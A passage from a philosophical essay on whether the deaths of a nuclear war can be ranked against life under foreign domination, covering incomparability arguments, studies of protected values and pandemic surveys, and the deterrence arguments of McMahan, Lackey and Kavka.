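Suppose we keep the fifty-year occupation of 250 million people fixed and vary the number of people the war kills. If the occupation is unranked against a war that kills 30 million and against one that kills 60 million, it must also be unranked against one that kills 45 million. If the war that kills 45 million were at least as bad as the occupation, the war that kills 60 million would be worse than the occupation. If the occupation were at least as bad as the war that kills 45 million, it would be worse than the war that kills 30 million. Any unranked wars therefore form a single unbroken range of death tolls, with wars below the range less bad than the occupation and wars above it worse.

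Even if the small-improvement argument succeeds, it shows only that this band is at least a thousand deaths wide. To show that the band is wider, defenders of the argument have to test whether the comparison remains unsettled after larger improvements. If someone still can't rank the two after the deaths in the war fall from 50 million to 40 million, that is better evidence for a wide band than if they remain undecided after a reduction of a thousand, and it is harder to dismiss as the result of too rough a standard. Boot thinks that large improvements can leave some comparisons unsettled. *Incomparability and the Huge Improvement Arguments* likewise finds "huge-improvement" versions of the argument more promising than the original. But a large improvement makes the third premise harder to believe, because some people who could not rank the original war against the occupation will think that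 saving ten million lives settles the matter.

People's own preferences suggest some limits to the band. Suppose the same 250 million people would either all die in the war or all live under the occupation. If each of them would rather live, the war is worse for everyone, and we can say so without adding up different people's losses or finding a shared exchange rate. So for an occupation like the one Kenny described in Warsaw, the band should end below 250 million deaths. If the occupier ran a slave state, many people might prefer death, and the limit would no longer hold.

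At the lower end, suppose each of the 250 million people would accept a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying to avoid fifty years under the occupation. Before anyone knew who would die, a war that killed 25,000 of them at random would then be better than the occupation from everyone's point of view, although those who died would lose far more than the occupation would have taken from them.

These limits are far apart, and they leave open how to rank most of the wars between them. Regan would say that no wars are unranked, and that there is only a range of wars for which we don't know the answer. Broome would say that this range consists of borderline cases. Someone persuaded by the larger improvements might think that almost everything between 25,000 and 250 million deaths is unranked. Kenny's estimate of tens of millions of deaths in the Warsaw Pact falls well inside these limits, so Grisez could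 accept the judgements about the curfew and the slaves and still deny that anyone could rank such a war against Soviet rule. But he could no longer give the lack of a common scale as his whole reason, because people can rank the extreme cases, which also lack a common scale.

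## Refusing to trade lives against liberty: the arguments and the evidence

People who agree that a one-hour curfew is less bad than 100 million deaths may still object when asked how many deaths a free press is worth. They may feel that anyone who names a number has stopped caring about lives or freedom in the right way. Some philosophers build on this reaction to argue that refusing to compare certain goods is part of valuing them, and that this makes the goods incomparable. The argument doesn't require closely matched options, so if it worked for life and liberty, it could apply far outside the middle band.

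### Friendship and money

In the best-known version, Raz imagines someone offering a person a large sum of money to leave their spouse for a month. Most people would refuse, and would be indignant that anyone thought they might accept. Raz thinks our society's conventions make this reaction part of marriage and friendship, so a person willing to negotiate a price has some other kind of relationship.

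Chang (2001), in *Against Constitutive Incommensurability*, reconstructs Raz's reasoning as an argument by elimination. Refusing to trade friendship for money shows a high regard for friendship, so the refusal must rest on some belief about how the two compare. A belief that money is better, or that the two are equally good, would not show high regard. A belief that friendship is better might, but Raz thinks that people who believed this should be eager to buy friends, and the people who refuse the trade aren't. The only belief left is that the two are incomparable. Raz concludes that only people who believe this are capable of having friends. He doesn't think those who prefer money are mistaken, because in his view they have chosen a life without friendship.

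Raz knows that people often give up friends for money indirectly. Someone who moves across the country for a better-paid job may lose touch with everyone at home, and few people would think badly of them for it. Raz argues that taking cash to end a friendship is different because it symbolises contempt for the friend.

Chang doubts that friendship requires believing that friendship and money can't be compared. Someone who thinks a friendship is worth more than a dollar can surely still have friends. Most people have never considered whether the two are comparable, and their answer when asked can hardly determine whether their past friendships were real.

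She also thinks the elimination leaves out the obvious possibility that people might rank avoiding any cash exchange first, having the friendship second and having the money third. They would then refuse both to sell friends and to buy them, while still thinking friendship better than money. Raz admits that this ranking fits people's choices but denies that it describes their values, since most of us don't think that people who pursue wealth instead of friends are acting against reason. Chang replies that sometimes they are. Someone who had all the necessities of life but no friends or luxuries, and an equal chance of getting either, would be making a mistake by going for the luxuries.

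Chang also objects that incomparability is symmetrical. If friendship cannot be compared with money, money cannot be compared with friendship either, so believing that they are incomparable cannot show more respect for one than for the other. When people call a great pianist "incomparable", they mean that she is far better than the rest. Chang suspects that Raz's argument is appealing because of this other sense of the word.

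Even if Raz were right, friendship and money would be incomparable only for people who take part in friendship, and might be comparable for everyone else. In *Introduction*, which opens a 1997 collection, Chang adds that people may owe it to their friends not to weigh them against money when someone offers it. They could honour that obligation and still agree, in a philosophy seminar, that friendship is worth more.

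### From votes to defence policy

Voting is the closest political parallel to Raz's example. Most citizens would find an offer to buy their vote insulting, and someone who sold their vote at every election would seem to misunderstand what it is for. Yet the same citizens may move to a country where they cannot vote because the pay is better, and nobody accuses them of despising democracy. This fits Raz's distinction between direct and indirect exchange well.

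It fits less well when lives are on the other side, as they were in the deterrence debate. Chang points out that "money" in these arguments stands for ordinary market goods, such as cars and cruises. If the million dollars would pay for an operation to save someone's mother, the choice is between a friendship and a life, and refusing is no longer obviously the loyal thing to do. A man who sells his vote to pay for his daughter's surgery breaks the law, but he may care about democracy as much as his neighbours do.

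One of Chang's objections is that incomparability is symmetrical, so it can't express respect for friendship over money. This objection is weaker for life and liberty, because someone who refuses to trade one for the other may want to show equal respect for both, and incomparability would suit that attitude. But a person could also respect life and liberty equally while thinking that a particular war and a particular occupation are on a par, or that one is slightly worse, so equal respect doesn't settle which relation holds.

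Governments also can't refuse in the way that citizens can. A citizen who turns down a bribe for their vote simply keeps the vote, but a government that declines to weigh war against subjugation still has some defence policy, which carries some risk of each. Boot takes up the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's question of how a government could choose the policy that contributes most to the public good if no scale measures the different contributions. Refusing to compare them doesn't answer it. Nor would it help to say, following Raz, that life and liberty are incomparable for some citizens and comparable for others, since one defence policy has to cover them all.

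Chang offers another explanation of why vote-buying seems so offensive. She calls one thing "emphatically better" than another if it is better and would still be better however much more of the other we added. A close friendship is emphatically better than a million dollars if it is better than that sum and any larger one. A country's free elections could be emphatically better than a tax cut in the same way, which would explain the indignation without assuming that the two can't be compared.

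This is a local version of absolute priority, close to Griffin's discontinuity. It does not make every liberty worth more than any amount of money. Chang doubts, for instance, that the freedom to drink cranberry juice in public is better than a billion dollars' worth of market goods.

Boot likewise thinks we can rank a society with basic liberties and enough to live on above a richer society without those liberties, although no unit measures both liberty and wealth. He thinks such comparisons succeed when one value is definitely more important than the other at the levels in question, and may fail when neither is. Life and liberty could well be a pair in which neither is definitely more important, but we would need a reason to think so other than people's reluctance to compare them.

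### Comparisons that serve no purpose

The American philosopher Elizabeth Anderson reaches a conclusion similar to Raz's from a theory of what value is. She thinks that for something to be good is roughly for it to be rational to value it, for example by admiring, loving or respecting it. Comparisons of value exist to guide these attitudes and our actions. If a comparison would guide nothing, she argues, it has no truth value, and the goods are incommensurable. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, it would then be neither true nor false that one good is better. Her view is therefore closer to indeterminacy than to incomparability, although the indeterminacy comes from the comparison's lack of purpose rather than the vagueness of "better".

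Anderson thinks some comparisons are pointless because nobody sensible would want to make them. A complete ranking of all the world's art, she thinks, would be foolish and boring. Other comparisons would spoil something, such as a free Sunday afternoon that people would do better to spend following a whim. Her most important cases involve goods that play different roles in our thinking. Suppose a woman can save her dying mother only by giving up a friendship. Anderson thinks the woman should ask what she owes her mother and what she owes her friend, and that asking which of them has more value would not help her.

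Chang replies that nearly any comparison could be useful to somebody. A judge in a youth art contest, for example, might have to compare a piece of doggerel with some subway graffiti. *What Money Can't Buy* goes further and argues that, once we can explain why we are comparing two things, we can justify a judgement about them. People can safely follow a whim only when the choice doesn't need a reason, and failures of comparison matter least in such cases. Chang also thinks the example of the mother and the friend proves less than Anderson supposes. It may show that the woman shouldn't measure the two in units of value or try to maximise a total, but she could compare them without doing either.

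The comparison of war with subjugation is, by Anderson's own test, among the least likely to lack a truth value, because officials who choose a defence policy have an obvious use for it. She could answer that they should think instead about what the state owes people. The ban on intending to kill innocent people, which Grisez and his colleagues defended, is a principle of this kind. If it settled every question of defence, officials would have no use for the comparison, but it doesn't. A government that gave up its nuclear weapons would still have to decide how large an army to keep and when to stop fighting an invasion and surrender. The ban permits many answers to both questions, and the government's duties to protect its citizens' lives and their freedom may favour different ones. The comparison therefore has a purpose, but that doesn't guarantee that it has an answer.

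### Regret and moral dilemmas

Some choices leave people feeling that they have done wrong whatever they chose, but this need not mean that the options are incomparable. In William Styron's novel *Sophie's Choice* (1979), a guard at a Nazi camp makes a mother choose which of her two children will live. If she refuses, both will die. The two deaths may be equally bad, and her obligations to the two children equally strong. The philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong calls such dilemmas symmetrical, because the same consideration supports both options. Losing both children is also clearly worse than losing either one, but knowing this does not make her choice less terrible.

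Jean-Paul Sartre's example of a pupil in occupied France is closer to the conflict between life and liberty. The pupil could join the Free French forces in England or stay with his mother, who depended on him. Different values support the two options, so there may be no systematic way to resolve the conflict. But his anguish is poor evidence that the options could not be ranked, because he had other reasons to feel it. He didn't know whether he would reach England or spend the war in a Spanish camp, and either choice meant losing something it could not replace.

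Griffin argued that people often mistake this kind of irreplaceability for incomparability. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone who chooses two scoops of vanilla over one of chocolate may miss the chocolate, even if they clearly prefer the vanilla. Thomas Hurka has argued that such regret can be rational, because the better option may lack something good that the worse one had.

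People can mourn even very large losses and still believe that the alternative would have been worse. If a country surrendered to avoid a war that would have killed 50 million people, its citizens could mourn their freedom for generations and still think their government had chosen the lesser loss. If it fought instead, liberty would not bring back the dead children, but their parents might still believe that subjugation would have been worse. Regret also occurs when only lives are at stake. A rescuer who saves a hundred people from one sinking ship, and so cannot reach ten on another, may think about those ten for the rest of his life without doubting that he went to the right ship.

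### Protected values in experiments

In the psychology paper *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?*, Baron and Leshner (2000) call a value "protected" if a person thinks no benefit, however large, could justify sacrificing it. They suspected that many people say they hold protected values because they haven't thought of the benefits that might change their minds.

In their first experiment, they interviewed 50 students in Philadelphia about 13 actions, such as exposing steelworkers to hazardous chemicals or electing a politician who had made racist comments. On average, the students said that 57 per cent of the actions would be unacceptable no matter how great the benefits. Leshner then asked them to think of benefits that would make those actions acceptable. The students could do this for about half of their protected values but changed their answers for only about a tenth, so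 they often still rejected any exception after imagining one.

A later experiment with 63 people online found a larger effect. When participants had to look for counterexamples to some of their values, the share of those values that they treated as protected fell from 48 to 34 per cent, while the share among their other values hardly changed. But of the counterexamples to values that participants had at first protected, 20 involved trading a thing for more of the same thing, such as some lives for more lives, and only nine involved trading it for something different. Someone who would sacrifice ten lives to save a hundred has given up the claim that nothing could justify a death, but this does not show how they would weigh life against liberty.

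In another experiment, closer to a government's problem, Baron and Leshner asked 52 people to imagine that they were president of the United States and had to cut public programmes. Sixty-four per cent treated the enforcement of civil rights laws against racial discrimination as protected, and 68 per cent did the same for life-saving cancer surgery for the poor. When participants had to choose between cuts to two protected programmes, they gave one priority in 53 per cent of cases, about as often as when neither programme was protected. They said that either cut would be wrong in only 7 per cent of cases. But in 23 per cent, about twice the rate for unprotected programmes, they said that such choices could always be avoided, and it is easy to call a value absolute if we expect never to have to choose between it and another.

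Baron and Leshner found that fewer people treated a value as protected when the harm was smaller or less likely. People who say they would never trade a life for money will risk their own by crossing a busy road to collect a prize. Someone who says that no number of lives could justify surrendering to a dictator might accept a defence policy with a slightly higher chance of defeat if it made nuclear war much less likely. A refusal to trade one certain disaster for another is therefore a poor guide to what people would accept when both are only risks, as they were in the choices Cold War governments had to make.

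### Lives and civil liberties in the pandemic

During the COVID-19 pandemic, Alsan, Braghieri and colleagues (2023), in *Civil Liberties in Times of Crisis*, collected about 550,000 survey responses in 15 countries, most of them in weekly surveys between March 2020 and January 2021. Respondents rated from 0 to 10 how far they agreed that they were willing to sacrifice their own rights and freedoms in such a crisis for the health and well-being of society, and the researchers counted any answer above 5 as willing. At the start of the pandemic, 77 per cent were willing on average, ranging from 42 per cent in Japan to 83 per cent in China. The researchers infer that many people, even in liberal democracies, don't treat civil liberties as sacred.

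A more detailed survey of 13,352 people in seven countries asked for something like an exchange rate between lives and liberty. For each of several restrictions, respondents gave the smallest number of lives it would have to save, out of every 100 people who would otherwise die of the disease, before they would support it. The average was about 43 for closing the border to foreigners, 49 for tracking the phones of infected people, 52 for arresting people who went out without permission and 55 for tracking everyone's phones.

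There is reason to doubt that these figures measure how people weigh liberty against lives. The average for a recommendation to stay at home was also 43, although everybody is free to ignore a recommendation. If the answers measured the value of the lost liberty, this number should have been close to zero. People required only about nine more lives saved to justify arrest than to justify advice. The question also didn't specify how many people would die without the policy, so "43 out of 100" could mean a few hundred lives or several million. Answers to this wording and to one that fixed the total were fairly similar, with an average correlation of 0.76. But someone who opposed a policy even if it saved everybody could answer no higher than 100, so the scale recorded a complete refusal as a very high threshold.

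The answers also depended on what people had just read. Half the respondents outside China saw information about how quickly the virus could spread and overwhelm hospitals. From the effects of this information, Alsan and colleagues estimated that a one-standard-deviation rise in worry about health made people 16 percentage points more willing to sacrifice their own rights and lowered the number of lives they required in return for tracking everyone by about 14. *The Health of Democracies during the Pandemic* (Alsan, Braghieri and colleagues, 2023) describes a related experiment in which some of 8,206 people in five Western democracies read how China and South Korea had infringed civil liberties to contain the virus. Those who read this became less willing to give up rights and more worried about losing them for good.

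Such shifts don't prove that people lack a stable view of life and liberty, since readers may have learned something about the size of one danger and adjusted sensibly. The researchers did not try to separate changes in how people saw the risk from changes in how much risk they would accept before giving up a right. Still, anyone using these surveys to set an exchange rate would have to decide which information respondents should have first, and that choice can't be determined from the survey results.

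Experience with losing rights also seems to make people less willing to give them up. South Koreans who had fled the North during the Korean War, or had a close relative who did, were much less willing to give up rights than other South Koreans. Black Americans were 8 percentage points less willing than white Americans, and in most countries poorer people were less willing than richer ones. These groups may know better what it is like to live without secure rights, or they may trust their governments less.

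Their reluctance may be more relevant to subjugation than the average answer, because most respondents were thinking of emergency measures by their own governments. In most of these countries, voters could remove the government that had imposed a lockdown. In Pettit's terms, such a lockdown is interference without domination, while rule by a foreign dictator is both interference and domination. A person could consistently accept a lockdown to save a few thousand lives and reject a foreign dictator's rule even if millions died as a result.

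Even if better surveys found people who traded life against political freedom at perfectly steady rates, their preferences may be real without tracking a true ranking, as in McCormick's example of going to war for freedom. One man might always treat a year of life as worth three years of political freedom, and another as worth thirty. Both have consistent preferences, but if there is a correct rate, at least one of them is wrong. If there isn't, and reason permits a range of preferences, as Rabinowicz's account of parity allows, both may be reasonable.

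### Why people refuse

Some people refuse to make these trade-offs because they don't want to seem callous. In *The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (2000), the psychologist Philip Tetlock and his colleagues studied reactions to what they called taboo trade-offs. Participants read about a hospital administrator deciding whether to pay for a child's transplant or spend the money on the hospital's other needs. They thought less of him if he took a long time to decide, even when he chose to save the child. If he had to choose between two children instead, they thought better of him for taking his time.

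Anyone who expects such reactions has a reason to reject the first kind of trade-off at once, whatever they privately believe. This explains why people refuse to price lives in money better than it explains why they refuse to compare life with liberty. People who regard both life and liberty as sacred would see an official who agonised over war and subjugation as more like the administrator with two children, and might respect the official for agonising.

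Other refusals express a moral rule about what a person may do. Baron and Leshner asked participants about a vaccination programme that would prevent 1,000 children from dying of a disease but would itself kill some children, and about seven similar cases. People with more protected values tended to set lower limits on the harm they would cause to prevent a greater harm. Earlier studies had found that people who treat forests as protected often say they should not buy shares in a company that destroys forests, even if the purchase would not affect any forest. They seem to care about not taking part in the destruction as well as about how much of it occurs. Similarly, someone who would never fire a nuclear missile to preserve a country's freedom may have no opinion about whether war or subjugation would be worse.

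A person might refuse to trade lives for liberty because they follow a rule against making such trades, or because they think the two losses can't be compared. We could try to tell which by asking about disasters that nobody has to choose. They might readily say that a medieval plague was worse than a foreign conquest of the same period, which would make the rule the more likely explanation. If they can't rank the plague and the conquest even after learning all they can about both, incomparability becomes more plausible, although the ranking could still be indeterminate, or there could be a correct ranking they don't know.

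Polls usually can't make these distinctions. Cold War pollsters asked people whether they would rather fight a nuclear war or live under communist rule. Someone who chose war might have meant that they would risk their own life, that they expected their side to win, or that they thought the deaths of millions less bad than subjugation. People who answered "don't know" could have held just as many different views. Pollsters could learn more by letting respondents say that neither outcome is worse. They could then ask those respondents about a war with a tenth as many deaths, to test how wide a range of death tolls they won't rank against subjugation.

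## Consequentialist attempts to rank nuclear war and domination

In the 1980s several philosophers ranked nuclear war against Soviet rule and used the ranking to argue for a defence policy. They agreed that war would be worse but disagreed about whether this made nuclear deterrence wrong.

Kenny allowed that the slogan "better dead than red" may express a personal preference rather than a moral judgement, and he said he would not claim the right to disbelieve someone who preferred being the victim of a nuclear attack to living under Russian control. But he thought few people could share this preference, and he asked his question about a bomb on Warsaw to make that point. A consequentialist also needs to know which outcome would be worse for everybody, and what people want for themselves does not settle that.

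### McMahan's argument

The American philosopher Jeff McMahan, in *Nuclear Deterrence and Future Generations* (1986), tried to make the comparison for everybody. He thought that a consequentialist could not rest an argument on whether she would personally find life under Soviet rule worth living. Asking which outcome would be worse for her own country is also too narrow, since it leaves out the enemy's population, neutral countries and everyone not yet born. His argument therefore makes three separate comparisons before it reaches a policy:

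- 1a. Nuclear war would be a greater evil than Soviet domination for future generations.
- 1b. It would be worse for people in the United States and in allied countries that the war would directly involve.
- 1c. It would be worse for people in countries outside the war, and for the Soviets and their allies.
- 2. So preventing nuclear war is considerably more important than preventing Soviet domination.
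- 3. The present policy of deterrence will very probably prevent domination, but it has a significant probability of leading to nuclear war, even within about thirty years.
- 4. Replacing it with a non-nuclear defence would make war less likely and domination more likely, but would not raise the second probability by significantly more than it lowered the first.
- 5. Other bad effects of the change, even together with the added risk of domination, would not outweigh the reduced risk of war.
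- 6. A policy is superior to another if it makes a very bad outcome less likely, even if it makes a significantly less bad outcome more likely. This holds only if the increase is not significantly greater than the decrease, and if the policy has no other bad effects that tip the balance.
- 7. So unilateral nuclear disarmament with a non-nuclear defence would be superior to the present policy.

McMahan left open the possibility that a small arsenal, kept only to deter a nuclear attack, would be better than both disarmament and the policy he compared it with.

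He wanted all three opening comparisons because each one adds to how much worse war would be than domination, even though 1b and 1c might seem enough to support premise 2. The worse war would be, the larger the added risk of domination a government should accept for a given reduction in the risk of war. So the argument requires a rough idea of how much worse war would be, as well as the judgment that it would be worse.

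### People alive at the time

McMahan's case for 1b begins with the prediction that a nuclear war between the superpowers would be unlikely to stay limited and would probably kill most people in the United States and the allied countries. Most people under Soviet rule found their lives worth living, and he saw no reason to expect Westerners to be different. If he was right, the war would be worse than domination for most of the people it killed.

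The evidence that people found life under Soviet rule worth living is good for Poland or Hungary in the 1980s. It is weaker for the Soviet Union of the 1930s, where famine, camps and executions killed millions, because only survivors could later say that life had been worth living. We can also infer little from it about life in a slave state. But McMahan needs to claim only that most people would find life worth living under the kind of domination the West was likely to face.

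Suppose instead that many people would rather die than live under Soviet rule. McMahan argues that domination need not be worse than war even for them, because they could still choose to die, whereas people who would rather live could not choose to survive a war. He thinks this answers those who prefer war because they value liberty above everything, since they ignore the wishes of everyone who would choose to live under Soviet rule. Russell had made a related point about imposing such a preference on others.

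This argument is attractive because it doesn't require adding up different people's losses. If everyone would otherwise die in the war, domination is no worse for those who would rather be dead, and better for everyone else. But it treats the preference for death as a preference about one's own life. Hook also objected to what Soviet rule would do to other people, and a man who cannot bear the thought of his grandchildren growing up under a dictator gains nothing by killing himself. Suicide may also be difficult or dangerous for the family left behind, especially if the rulers punish relatives. McMahan could answer that this still gives nobody the right to kill the grandchildren, who might want to live. That seems correct, but it is a claim about what people may do to one another, which a ranking of outcomes does not include.

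The argument also barely covers people who would survive the war. For them McMahan relies on the British military historian Michael Howard, who wrote that survivors would regard the old differences between the West and the Soviet Union as "almost insignificant" compared with the difference between life before and after the war. Howard's main reason was that any government able to run a devastated country would have to be authoritarian. Some people might still prefer the ruins to Soviet rule. McMahan replies that nobody can promise them survival, so a war may well not give them what they want. This shows that war would be a bad gamble for each of them, but not that survivors would be worse off than under domination. 1b therefore depends heavily on his prediction that most people would die.

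Premise 1c covers very different groups. McMahan calls it completely uncontroversial that war would be worse for the Soviets and their allies. He thinks a war might kill nearly everyone in neutral countries. Even if fallout killed only some of them, the economic collapse would probably produce governments as repressive as those of the Soviet bloc. Many of these people had less to lose from Soviet domination than Americans did. He asks whether it would be better to be a dissident in 1980s Poland or in Iran under the Shah, an American ally. For someone living under such a dictatorship, Soviet domination might be no worse than the present.

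### Future generations

Much of the argument depends on premise 1a. McMahan uses a point from Parfit to argue against the view that concern for future generations should make people more afraid of domination than of extinction, because people who never exist cannot suffer, while people born under a dictatorship can. If the Soviet Union dominated the world, different couples would meet, and couples who would have met anyway would conceive at different times, so different children would be born. Eventually, nobody alive would have existed if the Soviets had not won. As long as their lives were worth living, these people could not complain that domination had made them worse off.

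Any reason to spare future people from Soviet rule must therefore be impersonal, meaning that it concerns how good the future is and not whether it is better or worse for particular people. McMahan thinks that from this point of view, the existence of future generations must surely matter more than their freedom from Soviet rule, which he did not expect to last forever.

McMahan supports this with an argument about creating people. Almost everyone agrees that it would be wrong, other things being equal, to create a person whose life would be so miserable that it was worse than no life. McMahan thinks the best explanation is that doing so would harm that person. If being brought into existence can harm someone, it can also benefit someone whose life is worth living. Since we have a moral reason to benefit people, we have a moral reason to create people whose lives would be good.

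McMahan argues against the Complainant Requirement, the principle that an act cannot be wrong unless it is bad, or worse, for someone who exists or will exist. This principle underlies the obvious reply that nobody is left to complain if a happy person never exists. He imagines a policy that benefits people now but lowers the quality of life in the distant future, though lives then would still be worth living. Adopting the policy would be worse for nobody, because it would also change who was born, yet it seems wrong.

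This is a good objection to the Complainant Requirement, but it isn't enough to establish McMahan's conclusion. Both futures in his example contain people, and we can think it better that those people be well off without thinking it better that there be more of them. Narveson, who thought that creating happy people was morally neutral, could give up the Complainant Requirement and still deny that it is a loss if future generations are never born.

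McMahan also saw that his argument proves too much. Suppose people could double the number of future lives by settling a second planet. If the only reason to avoid extinction were the benefit of life to those who would otherwise never exist, failing to settle the planet would be about as bad as letting humanity die out. To explain why extinction is worse, he adds that it would end the development of human culture and take away much of the meaning of the lives of people already alive, who count on others to continue their work. These reasons support keeping humanity going, but they give much less support to the idea that every missing life adds to the loss.

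The choice between these views makes a large difference. Suppose a war would kill 500 million people and had a 1 per cent chance of causing human extinction, which would prevent 100 billion future lives. The expected loss of future lives is then a billion, twice the number of deaths. On Narveson's view, this loss does not make the war any worse. McMahan did not think that extinction was likely, and wrote the essay before scientists had developed the theory of nuclear winter, in which smoke from burning cities blocks sunlight and ruins harvests. He later added that the theory strengthened his case.

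McMahan's own answer to another problem may weaken 1a. If more good lives always made the world better, a vast population with lives barely worth living could be better than a smaller, thriving one. To avoid this conclusion, McMahan suggests that the quality of life matters more than the number of lives, and that below a certain quality no increase in numbers can make up for a further decline. He says the two values then become "incommensurable". This is closer to Griffin's discontinuity than to a claim that nobody can compare them.

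Suppose a war killed most people but left a small population that eventually recovered and lived well, while domination left a much larger population in conditions close to slavery. On McMahan's principles, the smaller future could be the better one. He avoids this result by assuming that a large nuclear war would greatly reduce both the number of future people and the quality of their lives. If he is right about both, and Soviet rule is not too harsh, we don't need to weigh the quality of lives against their number.

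### From the ranking to a policy

Even if the three comparisons succeed, McMahan still has to show that disarmament would reduce the risk of war enough. He thought deterrence was dangerous because each side was building weapons that could destroy the other's missiles, which gave both a reason to strike first. False alarms were common, other countries were copying the superpowers, and the policy sustained the fear and hatred most likely to cause a war. Without nuclear weapons, the United States would also have far fewer targets for Soviet missiles.

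He conceded that the United States would also be more exposed to nuclear blackmail, but thought the Soviets would have reasons to hold back. The United States might rearm, other frightened countries might build their own bombs, and a large and hostile population would be very hard to control. He admitted that it was "a matter of speculation" how much more likely domination would become.

McMahan does not count one or two nuclear strikes, used to force a surrender, as a nuclear war. He counts the deaths they would cause among the harms of domination. If such strikes did count as nuclear war, he says, his first four premises would presumably be false. But attributing these deaths to domination raises its death toll, which narrows the gap between domination and nuclear war that the rest of his argument depends on.

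Premise 6 is easy to accept when the added risk of domination is no larger than the reduction in the risk of war. In the invented figures used earlier, deterrence carries a 3 per cent chance of war and a 2 per cent chance of subjugation. If disarmament changed these to 1 per cent and 4 per cent, the total chance of disaster would stay at 5 per cent, but war would account for less of it. Anyone who thinks war is worse should then prefer disarmament, without having to say how much worse war is.

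If the chance of subjugation rose to 5 per cent instead, disarmament would have the better expected outcome only if war were more than 1.5 times as bad as subjugation. On the original figures, the chance of subjugation rises by eight percentage points while the chance of war falls by two. That increase is surely "significantly greater" than the decrease, so premise 6 would no longer apply.

Premise 5 is more troubling. The claim that the added risk of domination and the other drawbacks of disarmament would not outweigh the reduced risk of war is very close to the conclusion, and Grisez thought nobody could make that kind of judgement. McMahan himself had said in *Deterrence and Deontology* (1985) that it may be impossible to compare the lives of some people and the liberty of others with any precision. He could reply that precision is unnecessary when one loss is far larger. This reply to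 Grisez is reasonable only if the opening comparisons have already shown that the gap is that large.

### Lackey's fifteen to one

The American philosopher Douglas Lackey reached a similar verdict in 1982 with a much simpler calculation. As Lackey (1985) explains in *Immoral Risks*, he compared the most likely kind of nuclear war under deterrence, in which both sides would fire, with the most likely kind under American disarmament, in which only the Soviet Union would. He estimated that the two-sided war would cause at least fifteen times as many casualties. If lives are what matters most, deterrence is better only if a one-sided attack after disarmament would be more than fifteen times as likely as a two-sided war under deterrence. Lackey did not believe it would be, so he concluded that utilitarians should condemn deterrence.

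The ratio comes from multiplying deaths by probabilities. If a one-sided attack would kill *N* people, a two-sided war would kill at least 15*N*. Let *p* be the chance of war under deterrence and *q* the chance of an attack after disarmament. Deterrence then has fewer expected deaths only if 15*Np* is less than *Nq*, so *q* must be more than fifteen times *p*. For example, if a disarmed United States faced a 30 per cent chance of attack, deterrence would have to keep the chance of war below 2 per cent.

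This treats a small chance of many deaths as equivalent to a larger chance of fewer. Lackey defends the equivalence with the example of a dictator holding a hundred people. The dictator will either execute one prisoner chosen at random, or draw one of a hundred numbers and execute everyone if a particular number comes up. Each prisoner has a 1 per cent chance of dying either way, so Lackey thinks a prisoner has little reason to prefer one method to the other.

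The prisoners might disagree if they cared about more than their own survival. Parents in the group might prefer the single execution, because someone would certainly be left to look after the children. McMahan makes a similar point about war. People may be willing to risk their lives for their country because they expect others to live on, so we can't infer that they would all accept a risk of everyone dying together. But if collective death is worse than the sum of the individual deaths, the two-sided war is more than fifteen times as bad, and Lackey's case becomes stronger.

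Lackey's estimate of the probabilities is easier to dispute. Many defenders of deterrence thought that a Soviet attack on a disarmed West was nearly certain. If the probability of such an attack were 90 per cent, deterrence would pass Lackey's test as long as the chance of war was below 6 per cent. *Moral philosophy and nuclear deterrence* (Lackey, 1986), a review of Kenny's book, criticised Kenny for dwelling on how bad the possible outcomes were and never properly answering this objection. Kenny had said that nobody knows the probabilities, whereas Lackey preferred to argue that his opponents' figures were wrong.

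In the same review, he argued that since the main purpose of deterrence was to prevent nuclear war, the proper comparison was between different ways of preventing it and their chances of success, not between different disasters. This removes the need to weigh lives against liberty. It is a fair way to judge someone who wants nuclear weapons only to avoid nuclear attack. But many people also wanted them to keep the Soviets out, and a country that surrendered to a threat before any bomb fell would add no casualties to Lackey's calculation.

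Lackey notes that his original article also considered blackmail and other consequences. But including them in the calculation requires the missing exchange rate between deaths and subjugation. Suppose a one-sided attack would kill 5 million people and a two-sided war 75 million. If deterrence carries a 2 per cent chance of war and disarmament a 6 per cent chance of attack, expected deaths are 1.5 million under deterrence and 300,000 under disarmament, a difference of 1.2 million. But if disarmament also raises the chance of subjugation by 20 percentage points, it has the better expected outcome only if subjugation is less bad than 6 million deaths, which cannot be determined from Lackey's ratio.

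### Kavka's principle for choosing between disasters

Gregory Kavka, another American philosopher, had argued in 1980 that utilitarians could accept deterrence. He agreed that nuclear war would be a worse disaster for mankind than domination by the rival superpower, but he thought deterrence was less likely to lead to war than disarmament was to lead to domination.

Kavka thought that neither of the two best-known decision rules could plausibly settle the choice between deterrence and disarmament. The expected-utility rule, the usual consequentialist calculation, requires figures that nobody had. The maximin rule is to choose the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad. If nuclear war were possible only under deterrence, maximin would favour disarmament, even if the chance of war were one in a million and disarmament made domination almost certain. If war were possible under both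 policies, their worst outcomes would be the same and maximin would favour neither.

Kavka's alternative was the Disaster Avoidance Principle. It applies to what he called two-dimensional uncertainty, in which people can confidently rank the outcomes by value and by probability but have no reliable figures for either. McMahan quotes him as saying that, when choosing between potential disasters under this kind of uncertainty, "it is rational to select the alternative that minimizes the probability of disaster occurrence". He thought domination was more likely under disarmament than war was under deterrence, and that deterrence therefore gave the better chance of avoiding both.

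Kavka and Lackey reached opposite conclusions partly because they counted different things. Lackey's original ratio compares nuclear attacks by the number of people they kill, so a two-sided war counts for fifteen times as much as a one-sided one. Kavka's principle counts domination as a disaster too, and gives no extra weight to the worse of two disasters. They also disagreed about how safe deterrence had to be. Lackey held that we must be nearly certain of its success to justify intending such terrible retaliation. Kavka replied, in *Some paradoxes of deterrence* and the chapter that follows it in his 1987 book, that the acceptable risk also depends on how terrible the attack would be that deterrence is meant to prevent.

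McMahan objected that Kavka's principle may not determine which policy to choose. The order of the probabilities alone shows that deterrence has the better chance of avoiding disaster only if war under deterrence is less likely than domination under disarmament, and domination under deterrence is no more likely than war under disarmament. McMahan doubted both assumptions. The invented figures used earlier satisfy the first but not the second, since domination has a 2 per cent chance under deterrence and war a 1 per cent chance under disarmament. The total risk is 5 per cent under deterrence and 11 per cent under disarmament. If we raise the risks under deterrence to 9 per cent for war and 8 per cent for domination, the four probabilities keep the same order, but the total under deterrence rises to 17 per cent and disarmament becomes safer.

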